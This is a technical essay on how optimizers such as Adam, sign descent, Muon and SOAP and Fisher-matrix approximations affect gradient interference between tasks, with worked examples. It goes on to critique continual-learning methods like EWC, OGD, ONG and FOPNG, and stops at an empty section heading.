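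Suppose task A's gradient for a layer is [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and task B's is [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. To first order, a gradient descent step for A with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers B's loss by 0.2. A sign descent step of size 0.1 moves all four weights equally and has the same effect on B's loss. For A's gradient, UV' is the identity matrix, so the orthogonalized step moves only the two diagonal weights and leaves B's loss unchanged to first order.

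### Norms without angles

Every inner product defines a norm, but many norms come from no inner product. Those that do must satisfy

‖a + b‖² + ‖a − b‖² = 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖².

A norm comes from an inner product only if it satisfies the parallelogram law, ‖a + b‖² + ‖a − b‖² = 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖². For a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the largest-coordinate norm used by sign descent gives 2 on the left and 4 on the right. The spectral norm used by Muon gives the same values for the matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1). Neither norm therefore defines angles, so we need a separate metric to ask whether two updates from either optimizer are orthogonal.

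The test g_B'δ = 0 still works because it doesn't use angles. Let g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (1, −3), which have a dot product of zero. A sign descent step of size 0.1 for A is (−0.1, −0.1), which raises B's loss by 0.2. A step of the same size for B is (−0.1, 0.1), which lowers A's loss by 0.2. So interference doesn't have to be mutual. It would be with a fixed symmetric preconditioner P, because g_B'Pg_A equals g_A'Pg_B. We can also write sign descent with a diagonal P whose entries are 1/|g_i|, but then each task has its own P.

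### Adam lies between gradient descent and natural gradient

Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square. At step t, working entry by entry, it computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

δ = −η m̂/(√v̂ + ε).

The averages m and v start at zero, so Adam corrects them to m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ). The constant ε prevents division by zero. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) recommends β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. At the first step, m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so the update is −η sign(g), apart from ε. Later, v averages over roughly the last thousand steps and so changes slowly. For a short stretch, we can therefore treat Adam as having a fixed diagonal preconditioner, P = diag(v̂)^(−1/2).

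The diagonal of the empirical Fisher, like Adam's v̂, is an average of squared gradients. Kingma and Ba call v̂ an approximation to the Fisher diagonal and describe dividing by its square root as "more conservative" than the natural gradient. *FAdam* (2024) calls Adam a natural gradient optimizer, but a natural gradient step would divide by v̂ itself. Adam is more accurately described as one member of a family of preconditioners, diag(v̂)^(−α), in which α = 0 gives gradient descent, α = ½ gives Adam's scaling and α = 1 gives a diagonal natural gradient.

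Moving along this family can change the verdict on interference. Take v̂ = (100, 1), g_A = (5, 1), g_B = (2, −1) and a learning rate of 0.1, and leave out momentum:

| Power α | P | g_B'Pg_A | Change in B's loss from a step for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | identity | 9 | −0.9 |
| ½ | diag(0.1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | diag(0.01, 1) | −0.9 | +0.09 |

Gradient descent on A helps B, Adam's scaling leaves it alone, and the diagonal natural gradient harms it.

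Adam also falls between gradient descent and the diagonal natural gradient in how it responds to a change of units. Measured in the old units, the earlier change to φ = 10θ made the gradient descent step a hundredth as large. It makes Adam's step a tenth as large and leaves the diagonal natural gradient step the same. Kingma and Ba list invariance to diagonal rescaling of the gradients among Adam's advantages, and the numbers in Adam's update do stay the same when we rescale the gradients. But if the rescaling comes from a change of units, those numbers should change so that they still describe the same step.

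### What a fixed metric leaves out

Even with the right power, no single matrix P turns the current gradient into Adam's step, because the numerator is m̂, not g. With β₁ = 0.9, the current gradient supplies only about a tenth of m̂. If we switch from task A to task B without resetting the optimizer, the first steps on B mostly continue in A's direction.

Momentum can make an update conflict with a loss even when the preconditioner is the identity. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) studies physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation and have separate losses for the equation and for its boundary and initial conditions. At every step, the optimizer receives a direction that raises none of these losses to first order. Plain SGD preserves this property by construction. With momentum added, between 51.3% and 86.3% of steps conflicted with at least one loss,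 depending on the equation and the number of losses. Computing g_B'δ with the actual step δ detects these conflicts, but cosines between current gradients can't because they omit momentum.

The second average, v, changes more slowly. After 500 steps on task B, about 61% of its weight still comes from task A, so Adam scales B's gradients mainly by the size of A's. Resetting the optimizer removes this history, but the first step after the reset is sign descent again.

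Adam's scaling also ignores correlations between parameters. Let F = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. A diagonal approximation gives the updates (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same KL divergence, 1, while the full matrix gives 1.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. A preconditioner built from the diagonal is the identity, so it scales both updates equally even though the model is much more sensitive to the first.

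It is hard to say how much these discrepancies add up to in practice. In *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?*, Paka-Hegde (2026) measured them together with the ratio γ = √(δ'Fδ)/|g'δ| and interpreted larger values as greater distance from the natural gradient. In a network with 692 parameters, Adam's γ rose from about 3 to about 1,000. However, an exact natural gradient step has γ = 1/√(g'F⁻¹g), which also grows without limit as the gradient shrinks, so γ can rise during training even if Adam gets no further from the natural gradient. Dividing Adam's γ by the natural gradient's γ at the same weights would remove this effect.

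### Approximating the Fisher matrix

The Fisher matrix of a layer with a million weights has 10¹² entries, so nearly everyone who uses one approximates it. The approximation that takes the least compute and memory keeps only the diagonal, and it has the limitation just described. A second approximation, often combined with the first, is the empirical Fisher, which takes its labels from the training data.

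Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the name "empirical Fisher" is misleading. The training labels don't come from the model's distribution, so averaging over them doesn't estimate the Fisher unless the model already predicts that data well. In linear regression with variance 1, an example with features x and prediction error e contributes xx' to the Fisher but e²xx' to the empirical Fisher, which therefore gives more weight to examples the model fits badly. In a simple regression, they found that preconditioning with the empirical Fisher gave worse updates than plain gradient descent.

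Martens's one-parameter example shows why dividing by the empirical Fisher can fail near an optimum and why Adam's square root helps. The gradient is θ and the empirical Fisher is θ². Dividing the gradient by the empirical Fisher gives a step proportional to 1/θ, which grows without bound as the model approaches the best fit, whereas dividing by its square root gives sign(θ), a step of constant size. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that methods based on the empirical Fisher may work because they adapt to gradient noise rather than curvature. They also note that some third-party reimplementations of elastic weight consolidation and other Fisher-based methods use the empirical version, so a variable called "Fisher" in code may hold the empirical Fisher instead of the true one.

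Adam's v also differs from the Fisher in that it squares the average gradient of a batch instead of averaging the squared gradients of individual examples. Suppose a parameter's gradient has mean μ and variance σ² across examples. The empirical Fisher entry is μ² + σ², while v tends toward μ² + σ²/B for batches of B random examples. With B = 100, a parameter with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has the same Fisher entry as one with μ = 1 and σ = 0, but its v is 100 times smaller. Because Adam divides by √v, it scales the first parameter's gradient by a factor ten times larger than the second's.

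This seems to matter less than one might expect for rating the importance of individual weights. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) substituted v for the diagonal empirical Fisher in five uses, including model merging, pruning and elastic weight consolidation, and found similar performance overall. On a set of images split into ten successive tasks, elastic weight consolidation reached an accuracy of 75.96% with the Fisher diagonal and 75.30% with v. Without an adjustment for v's different scale, accuracy fell to 61.53%. Using v saves time because it is already in memory at the end of training, while computing the Fisher took about 20 minutes in the continual learning experiments. Since both are diagonal approximations, the comparison tells us little about how closely either one matches the full Fisher.

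K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps some of the correlations. For one layer and one example, let a be the layer's input and s the gradient of log p with respect to the layer's output. An update D to the weight matrix changes that output by Da and log p by s'Da, so the exact squared Fisher length of D is the average of (s'Da)². K-FAC stores only A, the average of aa', and S, the average of ss'. It approximates the layer's Fisher by their Kronecker product A ⊗ S, formed by replacing each entry of A with that entry times S. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full Fisher has 10¹² entries, while A and S together have two million.

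K-FAC's approximation amounts to averaging (s'Da)² over every pairing of an input with an output gradient, including pairs from different examples. Suppose one example has a = (1, 0) and s = ±(1, 0), and another has a = (0, 1) and s = ±(0, 1). The update D = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] changes neither prediction to first order, so its true Fisher length is zero. But A and S are both half the identity, so K-FAC gives the update a squared length of ¼ and treats it as interfering.

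A refinement, EK-FAC, keeps the eigenvectors of A and S but corrects the eigenvalues, as Garg and colleagues note. It uses the average squared gradient along each pair of eigenvectors. In the example, with the coordinate axes as eigenvectors, EK-FAC correctly gives a length of zero. The optimizer SOAP does something similar with Shampoo's matrices. *PINNeval* (2026) describes it as AdamW in a slowly changing rotated basis given by the eigenvectors of L and R. SOAP can therefore respond to correlations within a layer that Adam ignores.

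The term "Fisher-orthogonal" can be ambiguous even when a paper names its Fisher approximation. *Beyond the Mean* (Lu and Armour, 2026) uses K-FAC to train on very large batches. Its method takes the difference between two batches' gradients and keeps a part h for which h'Fg = 0, where g is the average gradient. The optimizer then multiplies g and h by F⁻¹, and the resulting updates are Fisher-orthogonal only if h'F⁻¹g = 0. With F = diag(1, 0.01), g = (1, 1) and h = (1, −100), h'Fg is zero but h'F⁻¹g is −9,999. The method still works because it uses h'F⁻¹g to decide how much of h to add. At moderate batch sizes, it trained 1.2 to 1.3 times faster than K-FAC.

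### Measuring conflict after preconditioning

Wang, Bhartari and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Alignment in Physics-informed Neural Networks*, compared gradients after each optimizer had transformed them, whereas most studies of gradient conflict compare raw gradients. Their alignment score is 2‖u‖² − 1, where u is the average of the transformed gradients after scaling each to length 1. For two losses, the score is the cosine between the transformed gradients. On the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, the scores of first-order optimizers fluctuated near or below zero early in training. Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer, Kron, kept higher, positive scores, and SOAP's were the highest. SOAP also solved the equations more accurately, with an error of 3.2% on one turbulent flow compared with 20.4% for Adam. But near initialization, no optimizer aligned the gradients consistently. For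 a simplified network with small random weights, Wang and colleagues proved that the score is equally likely to be positive or negative under gradient descent, Adam, Shampoo and SOAP.

The score can be negative even when the gradients don't conflict. If the gradients of n losses are mutually perpendicular, the score is 2/n − 1, which is zero for two losses and −0.6 for five. The Navier–Stokes problem has about five losses.

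The score also measures something different from g_B'δ. With a fixed P, the dot product of two preconditioned gradients is g_B'P²g_A, while the effect of A's step on B depends on g_B'Pg_A. For example, if P = diag(0.1, 1) and g_A = (5, 1), as in the earlier table, but g_B is (3, −1), then g_B'Pg_A is 0.5, so a step for A lowers B's loss. But the preconditioned gradients are (0.5, 1) and (0.3, −1), and their cosine of about −0.73 would suggest a serious conflict.

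This difference may explain why SOAP does less well on the direct test. When *Gradient-Update Mismatch* gave SOAP directions that harmed none of the losses, 14.4% to 57.2% of its steps still conflicted with at least one loss, roughly as often as Adam's did.

Results outside fluid dynamics are mixed. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) reports that the goals of small files and faithful images were highly aligned under SOAP and negatively aligned under Adam. It attributes the difference to conflicts that rarely line up with single parameters, so a diagonal scaling like Adam's can't resolve them. But in *Einstein Fields* (2025), which trains networks on problems in general relativity, Adam had about twice SOAP's alignment score in almost every epoch, yet SOAP reached a training loss 100 times lower. SOAP's advantage evidently doesn't depend on high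 alignment.

Optimizers also lead to different weights, which changes the raw gradients. In the two-loss version of the Schrödinger problem, *Gradient-Update Mismatch* found that the raw gradients conflicted at every step under SGD, at 40.8% of steps under Adam and at 25.3% under SOAP. The preconditioner can't have caused these differences by transforming the gradients, because the conflicts were counted before that transformation. Isolating its direct effect would require applying several preconditioners to the same gradients at the same weights.

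## Does projection in Fisher geometry protect old tasks better?

When people train a network on a new task, they can protect an old one by penalizing changes to the weights it relies on, or by removing the component of each step that would change the old outputs. Both approaches can use the Fisher matrix. Some researchers who replaced the dot product with a Fisher inner product reported better results, while others saw the network forget most of what it had learned. "Fisher projection" can refer to several formulas, some of which change the old outputs even to first order.

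### Penalizing changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains the new task B on the loss

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i(θ_i − θ*_i)².

Here θ* stands for the weights at the end of the old task, and F_i is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix computed on the old data. The penalty is the KL divergence between old and new predictions, estimated from the diagonal Fisher and multiplied by a strength λ.

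*Natural continual learning* (Kao, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) gives the Bayesian version of the argument. If we approximate the probability distribution over the weights after the old tasks by a Gaussian centered at θ*, its negative logarithm is ½(θ − θ*)'Λ(θ − θ*) plus a constant. The precision matrix Λ is the sum of the old tasks' Fisher matrices plus a term for the initial prior. EWC keeps only the diagonal of Λ. In theory, the weight λ on EWC's penalty should then be 1, but in practice people have had to raise it by several orders of magnitude.

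Kao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the path that training takes. Suppose the old-data Fisher is diag(100, 1), so that the old predictions depend mostly on the first weight, and the new loss has a constant gradient of (1, 1). With λ = 1, training stops at a sensible compromise, θ − θ* = (−0.01, −1), where the penalty balances the gradient. But the penalty's gradient is zero at θ*, so the first step is −η(1, 1), the same as it would be without the penalty. For the same movement in the second weight, a step in that direction changes the old predictions 100 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as a step toward the compromise.

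Natural continual learning (NCL) keeps the same objective but takes the steepest step under the metric Λ:

δ = −η[Λ⁻¹g + (θ − θ*)].

In the example, the first step is −η(0.01, 1), which points straight at the compromise.

The preconditioner here comes from old data, whereas ordinary natural gradient descent uses the new-data Fisher, which can enlarge the changes that disturb old predictions, as shown earlier. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) applies the ordinary version to a data stream that the network processes only once, mainly to speed up convergence and avoid large perturbations. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) is closer to NCL because it derives learning rules in which the old task's Fisher geometry constrains training on the new task.

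The second term in NCL's update, θ − θ*, is also necessary. A positive definite preconditioner slows movement in sensitive directions but doesn't stop it. Without a pull back toward θ*, a long enough run ends at an optimum of the new task, even if this harms performance on the old task. Kao and colleagues show this in a two-parameter problem, where preconditioned descent without the second term first follows nearly the same path as NCL and then drifts away.

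Kao and colleagues' best evidence that the geometry of the step matters is a comparison that keeps the objective fixed. They trained recurrent networks on six tasks that required responding to a stimulus, and compared NCL with a method that has the same penalty and the same Kronecker-factored approximation to Λ but uses Adam to minimize the loss. With λ = 1, the Adam version failed catastrophically. With λ between 100 and 1,000, it did about as well as projection methods. They suspected that the larger λ helped by changing Adam's preconditioner, which depends on squared gradients and therefore on the penalty. To test this, they used one value of λ in Adam's average of gradients and another in its average of squared gradients. Raising λ only in the average of squared gradients was enough to restore performance, while raising it only in the average of gradients helped less.

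NCL also beat EWC on two image benchmarks in each of three settings. In the hardest setting, where the network must work out which task an image belongs to, NCL did slightly worse than orthogonal weight modification (OWM), an older projection method. OWM multiplies each layer's gradient by a matrix that shrinks the gradient along the directions of the layer's past inputs. Kao and colleagues show that this matrix corresponds to the input factor of a Kronecker-factored Fisher, with the identity as the output factor. OWM therefore uses a rough approximation to the old-data Fisher, although its inventors motivated it differently.

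EWC's penalty can weaken if F is the empirical Fisher, which gives no weight to old examples that the model fits perfectly. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) divides out the size of the output gradient, so a well-fitted example counts as much as a badly fitted one. For regression with a single output, this gives exactly the Gauss–Newton matrix, which depends on how sensitive the output is to the weights, not on the size of the current error.

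### Projecting away stored gradients

Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) addresses the same problem without a penalty. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, store gradients of the network's outputs on old examples as the columns of a matrix G. For each gradient g of the new loss, the update is

δ = −η(g − G(G'G)⁻¹G'g).

The subtracted term is the part of g that lies in the span of the stored gradients, so G'δ = 0 and, to first order, none of the stored outputs changes. Since g'δ equals −η times the squared length of the remaining part of g, a small enough step cannot raise the new loss.

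OGD stores gradients of the scores before the softmax, since loss gradients nearly vanish on well-fitted examples. To save memory, Farajtabar and colleagues store only the gradient of the correct class's score, for 200 examples in their experiments on handwritten digits. Preserving only that score is a weaker constraint than preserving all the model's outputs. If there are two classes, and the correct one has a score of 2 and the other a score of 0, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.88. An update could raise the other class's score to 2 and cut that probability to one half without changing the correct class's score.

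In one experiment, a small network learned five versions of the MNIST digit images in turn, each with its pixels shuffled by a different fixed permutation. After the fifth version, OGD still classified 79.5% of the first version's images correctly, compared with 64.5% for EWC and 60.6% for plain SGD. When the images were rotated instead of shuffled, the figures were 75.6% for OGD, 61.9% for EWC and 62.9% for SGD. Large learning rates made OGD worse, because the stored gradients are accurate only near the weights at which they were computed.

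*Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* proves that OGD resists forgetting across a single task and that a modified version, OGD+, does so across any number of tasks. OGD+ also keeps samples from earlier tasks and recomputes their gradients at the current weights.

OGD requires an update δ to satisfy G'δ = 0. This condition compares the update with output gradients, so it needs no metric. OGD uses Euclidean geometry only to pick one update from the many that satisfy the condition. Garg and colleagues object that OGD works in Euclidean space, where two directions can be orthogonal and still interfere in their outputs. This is true of two updates, but OGD's condition does not compare two updates.

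That choice can still matter, because the stored gradients never cover all the old data. Suppose a model has three weights and the only stored gradient is (0, 0, 1), which rules out any change to the third weight. The old-data Fisher has the entries 100 and 1 for the first two weights, and the new loss has gradient (1, 1, 1). OGD moves the first two weights equally, so a step that lowers the new loss by 0.2 produces a KL divergence of 0.505 on the old data. If we instead use the old-data Fisher to choose the permitted update, the second weight moves 100 times as far as the first, and the same reduction in the new loss produces a KL divergence of only about 0.02.

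### Three ways to add a preconditioner

To get both the protection of OGD and the better choice of step, we need to combine the stored gradients G with a preconditioner P. There are at least three ways to do this:

- Project, then precondition: δ = −ηP(g − G(G'G)⁻¹G'g).
- Precondition, then project with the dot product: δ = −η(Pg − G(G'G)⁻¹G'Pg).
- Project in P's geometry: δ = −ηP(g − G(G'PG)⁻¹G'Pg).

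They coincide when P is a multiple of the identity, but otherwise they can give opposite results. For example, suppose the only stored gradient is G = (1, 1), with g = (1, 2), P = diag(1, 0.1) and η = 1. All the quantities are first-order, so we can read them as rates of change.

| Method | Update δ | Change in old output, G'δ | Change in new loss, g'δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| no projection | (−1, −0.2) | −1.2 | −1.4 |
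| project, then precondition | (0.5, −0.05) | +0.45 | +0.4 |
| precondition, then project | (−0.4, 0.4) | 0 | +0.4 |
| project in P's geometry | (0.091, −0.091) | 0 | −0.091 |

Preconditioning after the projection restores a component along the direction that the projection removed, so the old output changes. Projecting after the preconditioning keeps the old output fixed but raises the new loss. With two weights and one constraint, the only permitted updates are multiples of (1, −1), and moving by t(1, −1) changes the new loss by t − 2t = −t. Lowering the new loss therefore requires a positive t, but projecting Pg with the dot product gives t = −0.4.

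The two methods that use the ordinary projection, a symmetric matrix Π, change the new loss by −ηg'PΠg and −ηg'ΠPg. These are equal because each product is the transpose of the other, which is why both methods have the value +0.4 in the table. So if one order of operations fails to make progress on the new task, the other fails by the same amount.

Projecting in P's geometry avoids both problems. Let r = g − Gc be the corrected gradient, and choose c so that G'Pr = 0. Solving for c gives the formula in the list, and G'δ = −ηG'Pr = 0 follows immediately. For the new loss,

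g'Pr = (r + Gc)'Pr = r'Pr,

which is positive unless r is zero. The new loss therefore falls to first order whenever any permitted update can lower it. Among the permitted updates of a given length under P⁻¹, this one lowers it fastest.

This holds for any positive definite P, so holding the stored outputs fixed doesn't require a Fisher matrix. Plain OGD does it with P equal to the identity, provided SGD applies the update unchanged. The choice of P affects how much other old outputs change, how large the second-order errors are, and how fast the new task improves.

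### Why ONG forgets more than OGD

In *ONG*, Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati (2025) tried to combine OGD with the natural gradient. Their method, orthogonal natural gradient descent, multiplies each new gradient by F⁻¹, using the EK-FAC approximation to F. It also multiplies the old output gradients by F⁻¹ before storing them, then projects the new gradient using the ordinary dot product. Garg and colleagues say ONG projects before preconditioning, but its published algorithm preconditions first.

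The experiments used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on 15 permuted or 15 rotated versions of MNIST. Average forgetting is the drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the earlier tasks.

| Method | Forgetting, permuted | Forgetting, rotated | Final accuracy, permuted | Final accuracy, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGD | 4.2 | 16.1 | 82.7% | 77.7% |
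| OGD+ | 1.1 | 6.0 | 85.9% | 87.7% |
| ONG | 58.7 | 28.7 | 32.5% | 69.1% |
| ONG+ | 57.6 | 27.6 | 33.6% | 70.2% |

The network trained with ONG learned new tasks well but overwrote old ones. Its final accuracy on the first permuted task was 5.4%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. On the last task, it reached 96.4%, compared with 93.4% for OGD.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that there is a "fundamental tension" between Fisher preconditioning and standard orthogonal projections. The algebra supports a narrower conclusion. ONG's updates are Euclidean-orthogonal to old natural gradients, which means that

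(F⁻¹G)'δ = G'F⁻¹δ = 0.

This differs from G'δ = 0, so the stored outputs can change. It also differs from Fisher orthogonality to the stored natural gradients, which would give G'δ = 0 because F and F⁻¹ cancel, as shown earlier. In the running example, with F⁻¹ = diag(1, 0.1), the stored natural gradient is (1, 0.1) and ONG's update is about (0.010, −0.099), which changes the old output by −0.089. The update's Fisher inner product with G is −0.98, so it isn't Fisher-orthogonal to G either.

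ONG's proof that its step is a descent direction has a similar problem. The lemma allows any set of stored vectors, and its proof shows that the dot product of δ with F⁻¹g is never positive. But the first-order change in the loss is g'δ, without F⁻¹. If the stored vector is (1, 1), the precondition-then-project update from the table is (−0.4, 0.4). Its dot product with F⁻¹g = (1, 0.2) is −0.32, so the lemma's condition holds, yet the new task's loss rises at a rate of 0.4.

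The lemma still fails if the stored vectors are natural gradients, as in ONG. With g = (1, 2) the new loss happens to fall, but with g = (2, 1) the update is about (−0.010, 0.099) and the loss rises at a rate of 0.079. According to the lemma, the step is a descent direction with respect to the Fisher metric. The right test of this is the Fisher inner product of δ with F⁻¹g, which equals δ'FF⁻¹g = g'δ, but the proof uses the dot product.

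These errors probably explain some of the forgetting, but perhaps not all. The results include no run of natural gradient descent without projection, so we can't tell whether ONG's projection reduced forgetting, had no effect, or increased it. The paper also reports results for only one learning rate, 0.001. Multiplying by F⁻¹ can make a step much longer, and OGD's protection weakens as steps get longer. ONG's high accuracy on the latest task is consistent with larger steps. Stale gradients are a less likely cause. Recomputing them at the current weights cut OGD's forgetting by more than half on both benchmarks, but lowered ONG's forgetting by only about one point.

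### Two Fisher matrices in one update

Garg and colleagues' method, Fisher-orthogonal projected natural gradient descent (FOPNG), uses the new-data Fisher to limit the step and the old-data Fisher to define the projection. It looks for the direction v that maximizes g'v, subject to

v'F_new v ≤ ε² and G'F_old v = 0,

and then moves the weights along −v. Writing B for F_old G, we can put the solution in the same form as before:

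δ = −ηF_new⁻¹(g − B(B'F_new⁻¹B)⁻¹B'F_new⁻¹g).

This is projection in P's geometry, with P = F_new⁻¹ and B in place of G. The update therefore satisfies B'δ = G'F_old δ = 0, as intended, and a small step can't raise the new loss. The appendix proof omits an inverse from the projection matrix at one point, but the theorem is correct.

Garg and colleagues submitted two versions of the paper, on 19 and 26 January 2026, and not every formulation of the method has this property. The one discussed earlier, which looks for a vector u that brings F_new⁻¹u close to the plain gradient g, leads to an update for which G'F_old δ is proportional to

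G'F_old(F_new⁻¹ − I)g.

This expression is generally not zero. In the example, if F_old is the identity and F_new⁻¹ is diag(1, 0.1), it equals −1.8, which is larger in magnitude than the −1.2 change the unprojected step makes to the old output. The repair suggested earlier, matching F_new⁻¹u to the natural gradient, gives the update above. The benchmark results are evidence about Fisher projection only if the code used the correct version.

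Damping weakens the constraint. FOPNG adds a small number λ to F_new before inverting it, and again when inverting B'F_new⁻¹B. With a single stored gradient, B'F_new⁻¹B is a number, and the second addition leaves a fraction λ/(λ + B'F_new⁻¹B) of the forbidden component in the update, which is half when λ equals B'F_new⁻¹B. When the model becomes very confident on the old data, the old-data Fisher shrinks and B shrinks with it, so the constraint can weaken once the old task is well learned.

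### When Fisher orthogonality fixes the old outputs

Suppose the code solves FOPNG's problem exactly. The old outputs stay fixed to first order if G'δ = 0, whereas FOPNG imposes G'F_old δ = 0. The two conditions permit the same updates when F_old G and G span the same space. A simple case is an F_old made from exactly the stored gradients. If there are m of them and F_old = GG'/m, then

G'F_old δ = (G'G)(G'δ)/m.

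If no stored gradient is a linear combination of the others, G'G has an inverse, so the left side is zero only if G'δ is zero. Adding a multiple of the identity to F_old doesn't change this.

Using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix can make FOPNG permit updates that change old outputs. Suppose the only stored gradient is G = (1, 2). The full matrix GG' is [[1, 2], [2, 4]], and multiplying it by G gives (5, 10), which points the same way as G. FOPNG then permits the update (−2, 1), which leaves the output unchanged. Multiplying the diagonal matrix diag(1, 4) by G gives (1, 8), which points in a different direction. FOPNG now rejects (−2, 1) and permits (−8, 1), which changes the output by −6.

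Garg and colleagues use the diagonal Fisher in their experiments, and they build it from different vectors than those in G. Like OGD, FOPNG stores gradients of the correct class's score in G, while the Fisher averages squared gradients of log-probabilities, which depend on the scores of all the classes. So the two conditions generally differ in practice, and FOPNG does not have OGD's guarantee for the stored outputs.

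The Fisher constraint can protect old examples that aren't in memory, because multiplying a stored gradient by the full old-data Fisher gives an average of all the old examples' gradients, weighted by their inner products with the stored one. Suppose 99 of 100 old examples have the output gradient (1, 0), one has (1, 1), and only that one is in memory. For normal predictions with variance 1, the old-data Fisher is [[1, 0.01], [0.01, 0.01]]. OGD permits the update (−1, 1), which leaves the stored output unchanged but produces an average KL divergence of 0.495 on the old data. The Fisher constraint permits roughly (−0.02, 1), which changes the stored output by 0.98 but the other 99 by only about 0.02 each, so the average KL divergence is only 0.005.

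The diagonal Fisher works almost as well in this example, permitting (−0.01, 1). But it would do worse if the old examples depended on combinations of weights, as with the stored gradient (1, 2).

### What FOPNG's results can tell us

Garg and colleagues tested FOPNG on permuted, rotated and split versions of MNIST, and on split versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small color photographs. In the split versions, each task contains different classes, such as the digits 0 and 1 followed by 2 and 3. FOPNG stored 80 gradients per task. It had the highest average accuracy across tasks on Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR-10. On Rotated MNIST it was about level with EWC and ahead of the rest. EWC did very well on Split-CIFAR-100, where FOPNG beat the remaining methods. FOPNG beat OGD by a significant margin on all four benchmarks. On Permuted MNIST, FOPNG performed poorly and OGD did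 better.

ONG's forgetting was about 14 times OGD's on permuted images but less than twice OGD's on rotated ones. Garg and colleagues suggest that Permuted MNIST is an unrealistic sequence, because each permutation makes the images look nothing like those before them. A more specific explanation may be that ONG uses the new-data Fisher. A weight attached to a pixel that is nearly always blank under the new permutation has a small entry in that matrix, and dividing by the entry enlarges the weight's update. Under an old permutation, the same pixel may lie in the middle of the digit. A rotation of 10 degrees leaves most of the blank border blank. Neither paper tests this explanation, which could be done by running both methods with the old-data Fisher as the metric for the step.

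FOPNG's wins over OGD are hard to attribute to the projection because FOPNG both multiplies the gradient by F_new⁻¹ and uses F_old in the constraint, while OGD does neither. The paper includes natural gradient steps without any projection, and these performed poorly on most benchmarks, so the constraint evidently helps. But it doesn't include a method that keeps F_new⁻¹ as the preconditioner and imposes OGD's condition, G'δ = 0. If that method matched FOPNG, the improvement over OGD would come from the preconditioner and not from Fisher orthogonality.

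The measure of success, average accuracy, also mixes retention with learning. It rises if the network forgets less or learns each new task better.

Another result makes it less likely that an accurate Fisher geometry explains the improvement. FOPNG still performed reasonably on average when Garg and colleagues estimated the Fisher from a single random example, and batches of more than 16 examples helped only marginally. They present this as an advantage over EWC, which needs many more examples, but one example gives a very crude picture of which weights the old predictions depend on. Changing how heavily FOPNG weights the latest Fisher when it updates F_old also made little difference. Replacing F_old with the identity, or shuffling its diagonal entries among the weights, would show how much the values in F_old contribute. FOPNG also takes 40% to 80% longer to run than EWC or OGD.

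People can also apply an old-data Fisher after training, to the whole update δ. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) gives each eigenvector u_i of a "retention Fisher", with eigenvalue σ_i, the score σ_i(u_i'δ)². It then removes the highest-scoring components from δ. The scores add up to δ'Fδ, so each is that direction's share of the predicted change on the old data. The method can therefore remove a component along a direction with a modest eigenvalue if the update moves far in that direction. With a diagonal Fisher, it cancels the changes to the highest-scoring weights.

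Undoing an update one weight at a time can increase interference when weights are correlated. Let F = [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]] and δ = (1, 1). The two changes nearly compensate for each other, so δ'Fδ is only 0.2. Undoing either one raises it to 1. If we use only the diagonal of F, each weight scores 1, and undoing either change appears to halve the total from 2 to 1.

Outside image classification, the benefit of Fisher projection looks small so far. *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (2026) tests FOPNG on a language model with 256 million parameters, trained on eight kinds of text in turn. With each method at its best setting, forgetting was 10.3 ± 0.2 for FOPNG and 10.4 ± 0.2 for Adam-NSCL, which projects updates using the covariance of each layer's inputs instead of a Fisher matrix.

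## Does Adam undo the protection that gradient projection gives?

Most projection methods remove the protected part of the gradient and then pass the result to the optimizer. Plain SGD only multiplies it by −η, so the protection remains. Adam divides each entry of the averaged gradient by that entry's typical size. This can undo the protection by turning the step back toward a direction that the projection removed, or by enlarging a component that the projection only shrank.

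### The direction problem

The project-then-precondition row in the earlier table shows this problem for a fixed preconditioner. Adam applies the same scaling, diag(1, 0.1), if the second parameter's recent gradients have been ten times as large as the first's. This scaling turns a projected gradient of (1, −1) into (1, −0.1), whose dot product with the stored gradient (1, 1) is 0.9 instead of zero.

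Adam's scales can be unequal even when the optimizer starts fresh. Suppose a model has three parameters, the stored gradient is (1, 1, 1), and the projected gradient is (2, −1, −1) at every step. Adam divides each entry by its absolute value and takes the step −η(1, −1, −1), which changes the old output by η.

Adam preserves the protection in some cases. If each stored gradient involves only one parameter, projection sets that parameter's gradient to zero, and Adam's scaling leaves it at zero. The protection also holds if Adam scales all the parameters in a stored gradient equally.

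### The size problem

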